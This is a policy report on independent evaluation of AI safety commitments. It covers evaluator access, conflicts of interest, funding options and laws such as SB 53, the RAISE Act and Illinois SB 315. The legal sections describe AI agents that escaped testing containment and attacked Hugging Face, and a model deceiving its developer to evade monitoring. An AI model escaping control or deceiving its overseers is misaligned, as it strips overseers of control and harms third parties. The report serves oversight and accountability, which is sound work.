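This rule has a sensible purpose, since an employee may be mistaken or know only part of the story, and a company can't easily disown a statement it has formally confirmed. But when Apollo asks OpenAI to confirm something that only a few people knew, OpenAI may be able to guess who told Apollo, a risk that employees have probably considered since October's dismissals.

### How far this falls short of the pledge

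Critics quickly compared the agreements with Altman's promise in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessments were very narrow and that only two of the four evaluators seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None of the four could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Her comments appear in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*.

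If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve the company before they have a substantive conversation. Von Arx thinks evaluators need to interview staff because "they tell you what you're missing". Evaluators may most need to hear from employees with serious safety concerns, who may also be the least willing to talk if the company knows about it.

Korbak called the September pledge "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". He was in a dispute with OpenAI by then. Mother Jones also strongly criticised the agreements, and its parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright. But thezvi, who welcomed the agreements and praised the choice of evaluators, also concluded that the agreements didn't meet the pledge. He noticed that OpenAI presented them as supporting its commitments under the White House Accord and didn't mention what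 Altman had promised.

OpenAI replied to NPR that standards for embedded evaluation don't exist yet, and that evaluators can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. It expects to deepen the relationships over time and share what it learns with the industry. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, choosing those that mattered most for checking its safety claims.

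The lack of standards is a good reason to start with a few small assessments and see what goes wrong. It is a weaker defence if OpenAI is accused of breaking its promise, because there were no standards in September either. Under the published terms, OpenAI hasn't yet given evaluators employee-like access, even by METR's more modest definition. But OpenAI describes these agreements as a first phase, so it's too early to say it has abandoned the pledge.

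The next phase should show whether evaluators are getting more access. OpenAI could let METR do the full assessment it proposed, or report how many requests to speak to other employees it granted. Internal messages are harder to share because they contain personal matters and commercial plans as well as safety discussions. A company could still let evaluators search one team's messages from the weeks before a release, with someone independent removing the private material.

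In the weeks after the announcement, OpenAI also published figures on the perplexity of its base models over time. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and OpenAI suggested using it to track the pace of AI progress. The figures are useful, but outsiders can't check them without access to the models. Mowshowitz's *AI #197* reported in early December that Amodei had published a second essay, describing what he wanted from legislation and the steps Anthropic had already taken alone. If Apollo's four months began when OpenAI announced the agreements, they will end in mid-March 2027.

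## Does it matter who chooses and pays the evaluator?

OpenAI and Anthropic chose the organisations that now evaluate them from the inside, and Anthropic pays one of them. Such an evaluator has a reason to go easy on the company, even if its contract lets it publish whatever it likes, because the company can pick someone else next time. Embedded evaluation is too new for anyone to have measured how much this matters in AI, but economists have measured it among pollution auditors in India.

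### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required many of its more polluting factories to have an outside firm audit them every year. The auditors visit three times, measure pollutants in the factory's wastewater and chimney gases, and report to the state's pollution regulator. Each factory chose its auditor and paid it directly. The regulator could ban auditors who filed false reports, and no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, but everyone involved still thought the reports were unreliable. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues found in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) that factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, although a proper one cost around 40,000 at a typical textile plant. Many auditors apparently weren't taking all the measurements they reported.

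The regulator took part in the study from the start, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*. The researchers randomly selected about half of 473 factories for a new arrangement in 2009 and 2010, with four changes:

1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use it.
2. Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
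3. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the old arrangement, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for soot and dust from their boilers. The repeat readings showed that 59% did. Most of the auditors' figures were just below the limit, which made a factory look compliant without attracting attention. Across all pollutants, about 29% of readings falsely showed compliance. The new arrangement cut that to about 5%.

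Some audit firms worked under both arrangements at once, and they reported more pollution at the factories that hadn't hired them. Their honesty therefore depended on who chose and paid them, and the improvement didn't come from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones.

About six months after the last audits, factories under the new arrangement were also polluting less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. The effect was clear for water pollution but not for air. The dirtiest factories made most of the reductions, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. This makes sense because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for factories far over the limit. A few very dirty factories under the old arrangement raise the average effect. Capping the most extreme 1% of readings cuts it to 0.11 standard deviations, though Duflo and colleagues give reasons to think those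 readings were genuine.

The researchers introduced the changes together, so they can't say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, just when auditors' pay began to depend on accuracy, which suggests that the bonus helped. They also argue that each change would be weak alone. If factories still chose their auditors, those known for leniency would keep getting work even with repeat readings. If nobody repeated the readings, a factory could secretly pay its assigned auditor for a good report.

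### How much of this applies to AI

Duflo and colleagues warn that their findings may not hold in other industries. Gujarat's regulator could make a factory accept an auditor and could cut off its electricity if it polluted too much, whereas AI companies mostly admit evaluators voluntarily and can refuse one they don't like. A truthful report also changes a company's behaviour only if a regulator, customer or investor is likely to act on it.

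The market for AI evaluation is also much smaller than the one in the experiment, where 42 firms audited the factories in the first year. Only a few organisations can examine how an advanced AI model was trained, and only a few companies train such models. Suppose four evaluators are qualified to examine a company, but two of them do other business with it. Random assignment would then choose between the other two. This would still help, because a reputation for leniency would no longer win an evaluator the job. But it would be hard to ban an evaluator for poor work if that removed a quarter of the industry's capacity, so evaluators would have less reason to fear being caught doing it.

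Repeat checks should carry over well to tests with a definite result. Suppose an evaluator reports 50 test results, five of them wrong, and a second evaluator repeats ten chosen at random. The chance that the ten include at least one wrong result is about 69%. In the signalling model, repeat checks therefore raise the probability that outsiders discover an empty promise. The second evaluator would need the same version of the AI model, so the company would have to preserve a copy.

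A judgement, such as METR's view on whether a company's models pose a serious risk, is harder to check. Nobody can measure the probability of a catastrophe a second time and pay evaluators according to how close they came. Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical proposal for an alternative, in which whoever is in charge secretly changes something at random and sees whether the inspector reports it. For AI, a trusted third party could plant a known flaw in a copy of a model, such as a tendency to hide mistakes, and see which evaluators find it. An evaluator that found planted flaws might still miss natural ones, but one that repeatedly missed planted flaws would deserve less trust.

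### Responsible Care

The American chemical industry tried to regulate itself without outside auditors. Its trade association launched the Responsible Care programme in 1989, after the Bhopal disaster and other accidents had damaged the whole industry's reputation. All of the association's roughly 180 members had to adopt the programme and its six codes, which contained over 100 management practices.

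In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox point out that the codes told companies what to do but not what to achieve. A company could meet the requirement to keep reducing waste just by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and no outsider had to check the assessment. One of the association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

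Some scholars thought that embarrassment, shared values and the exchange of good ideas would be enough to improve members' conduct. Others expected bad companies to join to hide among good ones, or members to complete the paperwork without changing their practices. King and Lenox compared members with non-members and mostly agreed with the second group. They concluded that opportunism can overcome the pressure to conform, and that effective self-regulation "is difficult to maintain without explicit sanctions".

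The chemical industry became cleaner over time. Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reports that Lenox attributed this mainly to public pressure and greater efficiency. A member of Responsible Care could therefore point to its falling pollution even if the programme had contributed nothing. In response to the study, the industry said it had since replaced the old codes and added a mandatory security programme with third-party verification. King and Lenox studied Responsible Care before those changes, so their findings can't show whether outside verification improved it.

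The Seoul commitments resemble the early version of Responsible Care in some ways, since AI companies set their own thresholds and don't have to let outsiders check whether they stay within them. But AI companies publish their frameworks, which makes it harder for a careless company to look exactly like a careful one. The AI industry is also more concentrated than the chemical industry. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, notes that failed self-regulation often harms the whole industry. A company that makes up a large part of its industry would bear more of that harm itself, so it has more reason to make self-regulation work.

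Even so, somebody would have to be able to punish a company that didn't cooperate. The nuclear power industry's association did this in an unusual way, by twice giving its own assessment of a member to the government regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. The Frontier Model Forum could try something similar, but its members control it, so they would have to agree to be reported.

### Evaluators that take no fee

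METR avoids the most obvious conflict of interest by refusing money from AI companies and their executives. That policy would cover its work at OpenAI as well as at Anthropic, where it planned to use its own funds. *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, in Tom's Guide, reports that METR also assessed Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 under an unpaid agreement. Anthropic could review and edit the summary, but METR approved the final text.

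An evaluator that takes no money from an AI company still depends on the company for access. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that METR admits it has a reason to maintain a "cordial relationship" with the companies, because they let it test unreleased models and use AI products without paying for all the computing power. Losing this access would prevent an evaluator from doing much of its work, even if it had ample donations.

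Companies also control how long an evaluation takes. SecureBio, which tests what models can do in biology, agreed to examine OpenAI's Astra in five business days before its release, but got four and had to reduce the scope of its assessment. According to AEF-1, a standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. Gujarat's factories paid too little for auditors to take every measurement, and a short deadline can likewise keep an evaluator who charges nothing from running every test. Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power".

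Anthropic has since given evaluators another reason to stay on good terms with it by offering some of them more access than others. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers. Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge in public. Those in the top tier also get access like an employee's. METR is in the top tier and has six people working there, while SecureBio is in the lowest.

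Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish after SecureBio finishes reviewing part of Anthropic's risk report. A company can reasonably test a new relationship before sharing its most valuable secrets, but the prospect of more access could give SecureBio a reason to soften its review. SecureBio may well write what it thinks. Outsiders would be more confident of that if Anthropic published its conditions for expanding access and publishing rights in advance, or let another organisation decide whether SecureBio had met them.

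Personal ties can also create a conflict of interest. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, and other critics have questioned METR's independence because of its connections to Anthropic's investors and staff. Such ties are hard to avoid in a field where so few people have the necessary skills, and METR published unwelcome conclusions about Anthropic's risk report in May. Still, METR's refusal of company money doesn't address this criticism. It would help to know which of its staff and donors have financial interests in AI companies or close relationships with people who work there.

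### Anthropic's choice of Accenture

On 18 September 2026, Anthropic announced that it had chosen Faculty, Accenture's AI business, to evaluate its models. Anthropic says in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that Faculty will try to make the models misbehave, assess whether they act as intended and test their safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this kind of work. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, Anthropic pays Accenture directly for the evaluation and justifies this by the task's importance and urgency.

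Accenture also makes money by helping other businesses use Anthropic's products. In December 2025 the two companies formed a joint business group and planned to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use Claude (Anthropic, 2025). If Faculty found a serious problem with Claude, Accenture could lose the evaluation contract, and its consultants might find Claude harder to sell. NPR found that neither company's press release about the evaluation mentioned this conflict.

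Accenture's size could make it more independent in one respect. It has many other clients, so it could survive losing Anthropic, while a small evaluator with one big customer might not. Accenture had also announced a similar partnership with OpenAI, one of Anthropic's main rivals, days before the Anthropic one, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025). This might make Accenture less attached to Anthropic's success, although it would have the same conflict of interest if it evaluated OpenAI.

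The collapse of the energy company Enron is a reason not to rely too much on an evaluator's size to keep it independent. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, also earned millions from it in consulting fees. Koivula and Tlaie (2025) argue in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* that Andersen ignored signs of fraud because it didn't want to upset a valuable client. A large firm can survive losing a client, but the partners who manage that client may still do a lot to keep it. Accenture could reduce this problem by keeping its Claude business out of decisions about the pay and promotion of Faculty's evaluators, and by letting an outsider confirm that it does so.

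Other commercial evaluators may have different conflicts of interest. Goodfire, one of the four organisations working inside OpenAI, sells a platform for examining how models work. According to a press report described by thezvi, OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire had turned it down. The refusal is some evidence that Goodfire values its independence. But an evaluator's owners could make far more from such a sale than from evaluation fees, so they have reason to stay on good terms with a possible buyer. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols on disclosing conflicts and cool-off periods.

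### What the evaluators want

On the day Anthropic announced its choice, an industry group of evaluators published an open letter with five conditions that it thinks every leading AI company should meet. As set out in AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), they are:

1. Evaluators are independent and have full editorial control. No leading AI company owns or governs them, does other significant business with them, or makes payment depend on what they find.
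2. Each company admits several evaluators with different expertise, and lets them say where they disagree with one another or with its staff.
3. Evaluators disclose their methods, findings, access and terms. They can speak directly to the company's board, and the company can redact their reports only for a limited time and for specific reasons, such as security or privacy.
4. Companies don't retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions, and evaluators can count on keeping their funding after reaching them.
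5. Evaluators get the same access as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, including private conversations with staff, except where this would expose the data of customers or other third parties.

Accenture's appointment doesn't meet the condition on other business. SecureBio's current terms with Anthropic don't give it full editorial control, since it needs approval to publish. METR's terms with Anthropic come much closer to full control, because Anthropic can't veto its findings and METR can publicly question redactions. However, Anthropic keeps its models' architecture off limits, and it isn't clear that the letter's exceptions allow this.

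The signatories include independent academics such as Geoffrey Hinton, but also people who run or work for evaluators, including Transluce, METR and SecureBio. A ban on other business would exclude most big consultancies and leave more of the work to organisations like theirs. That is a reason to examine the rule carefully, but the Enron case suggests the rule is sensible.

Even with the ban on payment that depends on findings, a company could pay the agreed flat fee and then hire someone else after a bad report. The evaluator would know this while writing the report. In Gujarat, the researchers broke the link between findings and future work by taking the choice of auditor away from the factory as well as changing who paid. The letter's call for secure funding partly addresses the problem, but companies could still choose their evaluators.

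### Four ways to pay

Koivula and Tlaie propose an industry fund that would both choose and pay evaluators. Each leading AI company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. A company spending $20 billion a year would pay $10 million, and one spending $100 billion would pay $50 million. An independent non-profit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. Evaluators would have a protected way to report interference, and none could stay with the same company indefinitely.

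Rotating auditors alone may not achieve much, since Gujarat already limited them to three years at the same factory when 29% of readings falsely showed compliance. The independent administrator is also essential, and the fund would need a named successor from the start. Otherwise it could come under industry management, as the AI Safety Fund did.

Charitable money and public money are the main alternatives to fees and a levy. Each way of paying creates a different conflict:

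| Who pays | Who chooses the evaluator | Main conflict | What would reduce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company under evaluation | The company | A critical report could cost the evaluator its next contract | Long contracts that the company can't cancel because of a finding |
| Philanthropic donors | Donors decide whom to fund, but the company decides whom to admit | Evaluators need the company's goodwill and may share their donors' views or interests | Many donors, with their AI investments disclosed, and guaranteed access |
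| All leading AI companies, through a levy | The fund | Companies may push for lenient rules or threaten to stop paying | Compulsory payments and a board that the companies don't control |
| Government | A public agency | Officials may protect an important national industry or punish a company they dislike | Secure budgets and published reports |

Philanthropy has given METR more independence than client fees would, but Koivula and Tlaie consider it too small and unpredictable to pay for evaluation across the industry. Governments could provide steadier funding, and they are the only payers discussed here that could force a company to give an evaluator access. But an agency that depends on politicians for its budget might hesitate to delay a model those politicians are proud of.

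Insurance could eventually become another source of money. Koivula and Tlaie describe how a boiler explosion at a German brewery in 1865 led more than 20 entrepreneurs to set up an association that inspected and insured boilers. An insurer has good reason to want honest inspections, since it has to pay if a boiler explodes. The same arrangement could work for ordinary AI accidents. It would work less well for the catastrophes that safety frameworks mainly address, because a single one might cost more than any insurer could pay.

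A levy comes closest to what worked in Gujarat, provided the fund assigns evaluators and pays someone else to check a sample of their work. The companies could set up such a fund without waiting for a law. Anthropic says funding should eventually come from pooled or government sources. It could start by paying Accenture's fee into a fund run by people with no stake in AI companies or evaluators, and letting them decide who does the work next.

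## What legal force do the commitments have?

AI companies have mostly decided for themselves whether to keep their safety promises and which outsiders can check. A promise to the public doesn't usually bind a company, because a contract needs an exchange and the public gives nothing in return for a safety framework. A law can change that by requiring the company to follow its own framework or to hire an outsider to check. Consumer law may also apply if the promise misled people, and California relied partly on that argument when it sued OpenAI in November 2026.

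### Laws that make a company follow its own framework

California's SB 53 places its main duties on companies that have trained a model using more than 10^26 calculations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), these companies must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. The framework must describe how the company approaches ten subjects, including danger thresholds, safeguards, the security of unreleased models and the risks from models it uses only internally.

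A company's own promises have legal force because the law requires the company to "comply with" them. Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.15* (2026) lists a developer's failure to comply with its own framework among the violations in the law's penalty section. Suppose a framework says the company will test every new model for biological risks before release. Skipping the test might have embarrassed the company before 2026, but now the state can seek a fine.

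SB 53 also forbids these companies from making materially false or misleading statements about whether they are following their frameworks. It exempts good-faith statements that were reasonable at the time, but outsiders may need a company's internal records to judge whether a statement qualifies.

A company can still revise its framework at any time. If the change is material, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but the law sets no waiting period. A company could therefore drop a promise on Monday, release a model that would have broken it on Tuesday, and publish its justification a few weeks later.

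This law penalizes companies for departing from the frameworks they write to comply with it, so the penalty may not cover promises that appear only in Anthropic's separate, voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic still can't lawfully mislead people about how it manages catastrophic risk, in that policy or anywhere else.

The fines are small for companies of this size. Legislators cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million before passing the bill, according to a California State Assembly analysis. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million about every ten and a half minutes.

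New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, covers the same kind of company and copies much of California's wording, but it is stricter in some ways. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* requires the framework to describe "in detail" how the company handles each subject. It also creates an office within the state's financial regulator, paid for by the large developers, which can write rules and consider additional reporting requirements. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, which is a tenth of what the limits were before the amendment, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The act gives customers and employees no right to sue, so the penalties depend on the attorney general's willingness to bring a case.

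Both states require companies to report critical safety incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. However, the definition is narrow enough that OpenAI may not have had to report the attack on Hugging Face. Three of the four types of incident involve death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk, which both laws define as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Lawyers could argue over whether OpenAI's agents did that.

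Leading companies have mostly welcomed these laws. Anthropic supported SB 53, and OpenAI has endorsed the states' shared approach as the basis for a de facto national standard, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. Their support is unsurprising because they already had frameworks, and the laws mainly add the threat of a penalty. A large developer with no framework would have to change more.

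### Europe's duties and its voluntary code

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" to assess and reduce the risks, test their models, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. These duties apply even if a company has promised very little. The law presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations poses systemic risk.

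The EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is much more detailed than California's law. Signing is voluntary. A company that follows the code can use it to show that it meets the requirements of EU law, while a company that doesn't sign has to show this some other way. The code asks signatories for a safety framework, a report on each model and independent outside evaluation. A company can skip the outside evaluation in some cases, including when it has looked for a qualified evaluator and failed to find one.

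Departing from the code isn't an offence in itself, but it could lead the European Commission to ask whether the company has broken the act. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine these developers up to 3% of their worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the company with $50 billion in revenue, 3% would be $1.5 billion, or 1,500 times California's maximum for one violation.

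### Compulsory audits in Illinois

Neither California nor New York requires anyone outside an AI company to check its compliance. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations* reports that early California proposals included third-party audits, and MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that earlier New York drafts did too. Legislators in both states left the audits out of the final laws.

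Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, requires large developers to hire an independent third party each year to audit their compliance (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audits aren't due to start until 2028 (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). According to Wilson Sonsini (2026), the duty to have a framework also begins in 2028, so the auditors will have frameworks to check.

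According to Carahsoft's *Illinois SB 315* (2026), a summary by a technology reseller, the auditor can't have a financial interest in the developer, and the developer must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days. The first rule would exclude an auditor that owned shares in the developer. It is less clear whether it would exclude a firm like Accenture, which earns money by helping other businesses use Anthropic's products. That may depend on how officials interpret "financial interest".

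Illinois requires audits but has the audited company hire the auditor, as Gujarat did before the experiment, so the law doesn't ensure honest audits. Illinois could assign auditors to companies and have their checks repeated, as the experiment did. Even an honest audit will mainly be a compliance review, which a company with a weak framework could pass.

| Law | Companies with the main duties | Outside checks | Maximum penalty | Start |
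|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Over 10^26 training calculations and $500 million in revenue | Not compulsory, but the framework must cover the company's approach to them | $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Same as California | Not compulsory, but the framework must cover them in detail | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 1 January 2027 |
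| Illinois SB 315 | Nearly the same as California | Annual independent audit | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 1 January 2027, with audits from 2028 |
| EU AI Act | Developers of models that pose systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 training calculations | The voluntary code asks for outside evaluation, with exceptions | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |

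### When a safety claim counts as deception

American states have long had consumer protection laws against deceiving the public. These laws cover a company's claims about any danger, whereas the new AI laws concentrate on catastrophes. In June 2026, Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT under its deceptive practices law, seeking up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). By November, at least eight states were suing OpenAI over harm they say ChatGPT caused users.

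Consumer law works best against specific claims. If a company falsely says that it monitors every test, a court can compare the statement with the facts. American courts usually treat a vague boast, such as a claim to take safety extremely seriously, as "puffery", meaning sales talk that no reasonable person would rely on. Most of the principles that companies published around 2018 would be hard to enforce because they are similarly vague.

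### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI's for-profit company over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls several of OpenAI's assurances misleading. OpenAI had told the public that it used appropriate safeguards throughout development, monitored its models robustly and tested them in secure, closed environments. According to the complaint, it had also said that it kept its experiments under strict control and constant oversight.

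California alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs for weeks before the attack that its agents were getting out. The state also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards couldn't contain the models. OpenAI says it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, days after it happened.

The claim about deception comes under California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state doesn't generally have to prove that OpenAI meant to lie, only that its statements were likely to deceive people. The outcome may therefore depend largely on OpenAI's exact words. "Constant oversight" is a factual statement that records could disprove, while OpenAI could argue that "robust" is a matter of opinion.

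The other claim is that OpenAI created a public nuisance, meaning something that harms a whole community or a considerable number of people. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) summarises the state's argument that the danger of unsafe testing outweighs its social value. This claim doesn't depend on any promise, so a win on nuisance alone would do little to clarify the legal force of safety commitments. It could, however, expose a developer to liability even if it had promised nothing.

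The complaint's front page cites these two older laws and not SB 53. One possible reason is that the Unfair Competition Law has no exemption like SB 53's for reasonable statements made in good faith. The Unfair Competition Law's penalties are up to $2,500 per violation for each defendant, so the total depends on what the court counts as a violation. OpenAI has told the state that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If the court counted 80 violations for each of the two named defendants, the penalties could reach $400,000. If a million customers had seen a misleading statement and the court counted each customer as a violation, the limit would be $2.5 billion per defendant.

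Bonta also wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). An order about how OpenAI may test its models would probably do more for safety than a modest fine.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit seems to single out his company for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) reports that he also pointed to OpenAI's technical report, the separate independent report, its notices to affected organisations and its stronger safeguards. These steps may influence what a judge orders OpenAI to do now, but they don't show that its earlier assurances were true. The independent report can't settle whether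 they were, because OpenAI's agreement with the investigators excluded the question of how well its safeguards had worked.

The two sides also disagree about OpenAI's cooperation. In its complaint, the state says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external messages. OpenAI says it has dealt constructively with the attorney general and will continue to. If the case goes ahead, the court can order OpenAI to hand over internal records, including some that evaluators haven't seen. The public might not see all of them, because courts can keep trade secrets confidential.

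Reuters' *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety* covered Bonta's defence of the suit in his newsletter on 22 November. No court had ruled on his claims by then. The figure of more than 80 is OpenAI's own count of times it lost control, not a count of confirmed cyberattacks by its agents.

California may have another way to enforce some of OpenAI's promises. When Attorney General Rob Bonta cleared the company's restructuring in 2025, he and OpenAI signed a binding agreement that included security commitments, according to a POLITICO report described in Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). One commitment was to have an internal committee review the safety and security of each model. Such a promise is stronger than one in a blog post because OpenAI made it to an official whose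 approval it needed. Other regulators could ask for similar promises when a company wants their consent to a merger or reorganisation.

### The White House Accord

The White House Accord of September 2026, which includes independent evaluation, is voluntary, and a company that ignored it would face no fine under the accord itself. Illinois's law is narrower in that it concentrates on compliance, but the attorney general can act against a company that breaks it.

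Signing the accord could still have legal consequences. If a company told customers that outsiders had examined its models under the accord when they hadn't, a state could treat that as a deceptive claim. But the state would be punishing the false statement, so it would have much weaker grounds for a case against a company that said nothing about the accord.

### Do penalties reward vague promises?

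Penalising a company for breaking its own promises gives it a reason to promise less. Suppose one company promises to stop training within 24 hours if a model passes a particular hacking test, and another promises to take "appropriate action" if it becomes concerned about hacking. Both models pass the test, and both companies keep training. The state can easily show that the first company broke its promise, but it would struggle to prove that the second did, even though the second company was no more careful.

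Larger fines would strengthen the incentive to write vague commitments. Suppose a company thinks there is a 5% chance that it will break a specific promise and that the state would certainly find out. A $1 million fine adds $50,000 to the promise's expected cost, too little to matter to a large developer. A $1.5 billion fine would add $75 million, and the company's lawyers would probably insist on softer wording. Legislators who raised the fines without specifying what a framework must contain could end up with vaguer frameworks.

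There isn't yet good evidence that SB 53 has made companies' frameworks vaguer. Companies were already using phrases like "may consider" before the law took effect, and OpenAI gave itself room to adjust its requirements in April 2025, months before California passed it. Less than two months after the law took effect, Anthropic dropped its firm promise to pause, but that promise was in its voluntary policy, and Anthropic gave other reasons for the change. Researchers could test the law's effect by comparing changes in wording at companies above and below the $500 million threshold. If only the larger companies' frameworks became vaguer after January 2026, the law would be a more plausible cause.

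Legislators could reduce the incentive by making vagueness a violation too. New York's requirement to describe safeguards "in detail" may do this, because the state can also penalise a company for failing to publish a compliant document. An official could argue that "appropriate action" isn't detailed enough. California only requires a company to describe how it "approaches" each subject, which a general statement might satisfy. But New York's wording doesn't limit how high a danger threshold can be, so a company could still write a detailed but weak framework.

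The EU avoids more of the problem by attaching its large fines to legal duties. A company can't reduce those duties by writing a less demanding framework, so it has less to gain from vagueness. But officials then have to decide what counts as adequate safety in a field where experts disagree and models change every few months. They could set minimum requirements for the best-understood dangers, such as help with making biological weapons, and let companies propose their own rules for the rest.

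A waiting period would help keep companies from weakening promises just before they come due. A state could require 90 days' notice before a company relaxes a safeguard, while letting it tighten one immediately. So that a company wouldn't have to keep running a test it knew to be useless, the rule could let it replace the test at once if an outside evaluator agreed that the new one was at least as strict.

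Auditors could also discourage vague wording without a fine. They could sort a framework's provisions into those the company followed, those it didn't, and those too vague to check. If a company's published summary showed that it had followed 30 provisions and that another 20 were too vague to check, its customers would know to ask about the 20. Illinois could ask for this in the first audits in 2028.

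## What would an independent evaluation have to establish?

From 2028, auditors in Illinois will check whether large AI companies follow their own safety frameworks. A company could pass every audit without making its models any safer, so anyone deciding whether to rely on a safety promise needs to know more than whether the company kept it. An independent evaluation would have to establish five separate claims. For each claim, the last column of the table gives a reason the promise might not deserve much trust even if the claim is true.

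| Claim | Evidence it needs | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The text commits the company to something checkable | Exact wording that names an action and says when it applies | The company may not do it |
| The company did it | Records that the evaluator chose, and interviews with staff | The tests or safeguards may not work |
| Doing it reduced the risk | Results with and without the safeguard, against realistic threats | The company might have done it anyway |
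| It would not have happened for commercial reasons alone | Cases where it cost the company money, and comparisons with companies that made no such promise | The evaluator may have left out bad news |
| The body reporting this was free to report the opposite | Its contract, its funding and its past unfavourable reports | The evaluator may have made an honest mistake |

Evaluators of charities and public programmes already ask some of these questions. Utilization-Focused Evaluation's *Principles-Focused Evaluation* recommends asking whether a principle means something to the people expected to follow it, whether they follow it, and whether following it brings the desired results. AI companies gain a lot when people believe their promises, so an evaluator also has to ask what the company would have done without the promise, and whether the person reporting on it could have given a different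 answer.

Small doubts about each claim add up. Suppose a reader is 80% sure that a promise is checkable, and 80% sure of each of the next three claims if the earlier ones hold. She should put the chance that all four hold at about 41% (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8).

### Making a promise checkable

Before checking a promise, a reviewer has to know what would count as breaking it. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways to turn a framework's wording into something a reviewer can score.

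The easiest method is to grade each commitment as the company wrote it, for instance as pass or fail. Readers can easily match the grades to the framework, but reviewers may disagree about what a vague commitment requires, as the two scorers of the White House commitments often did.

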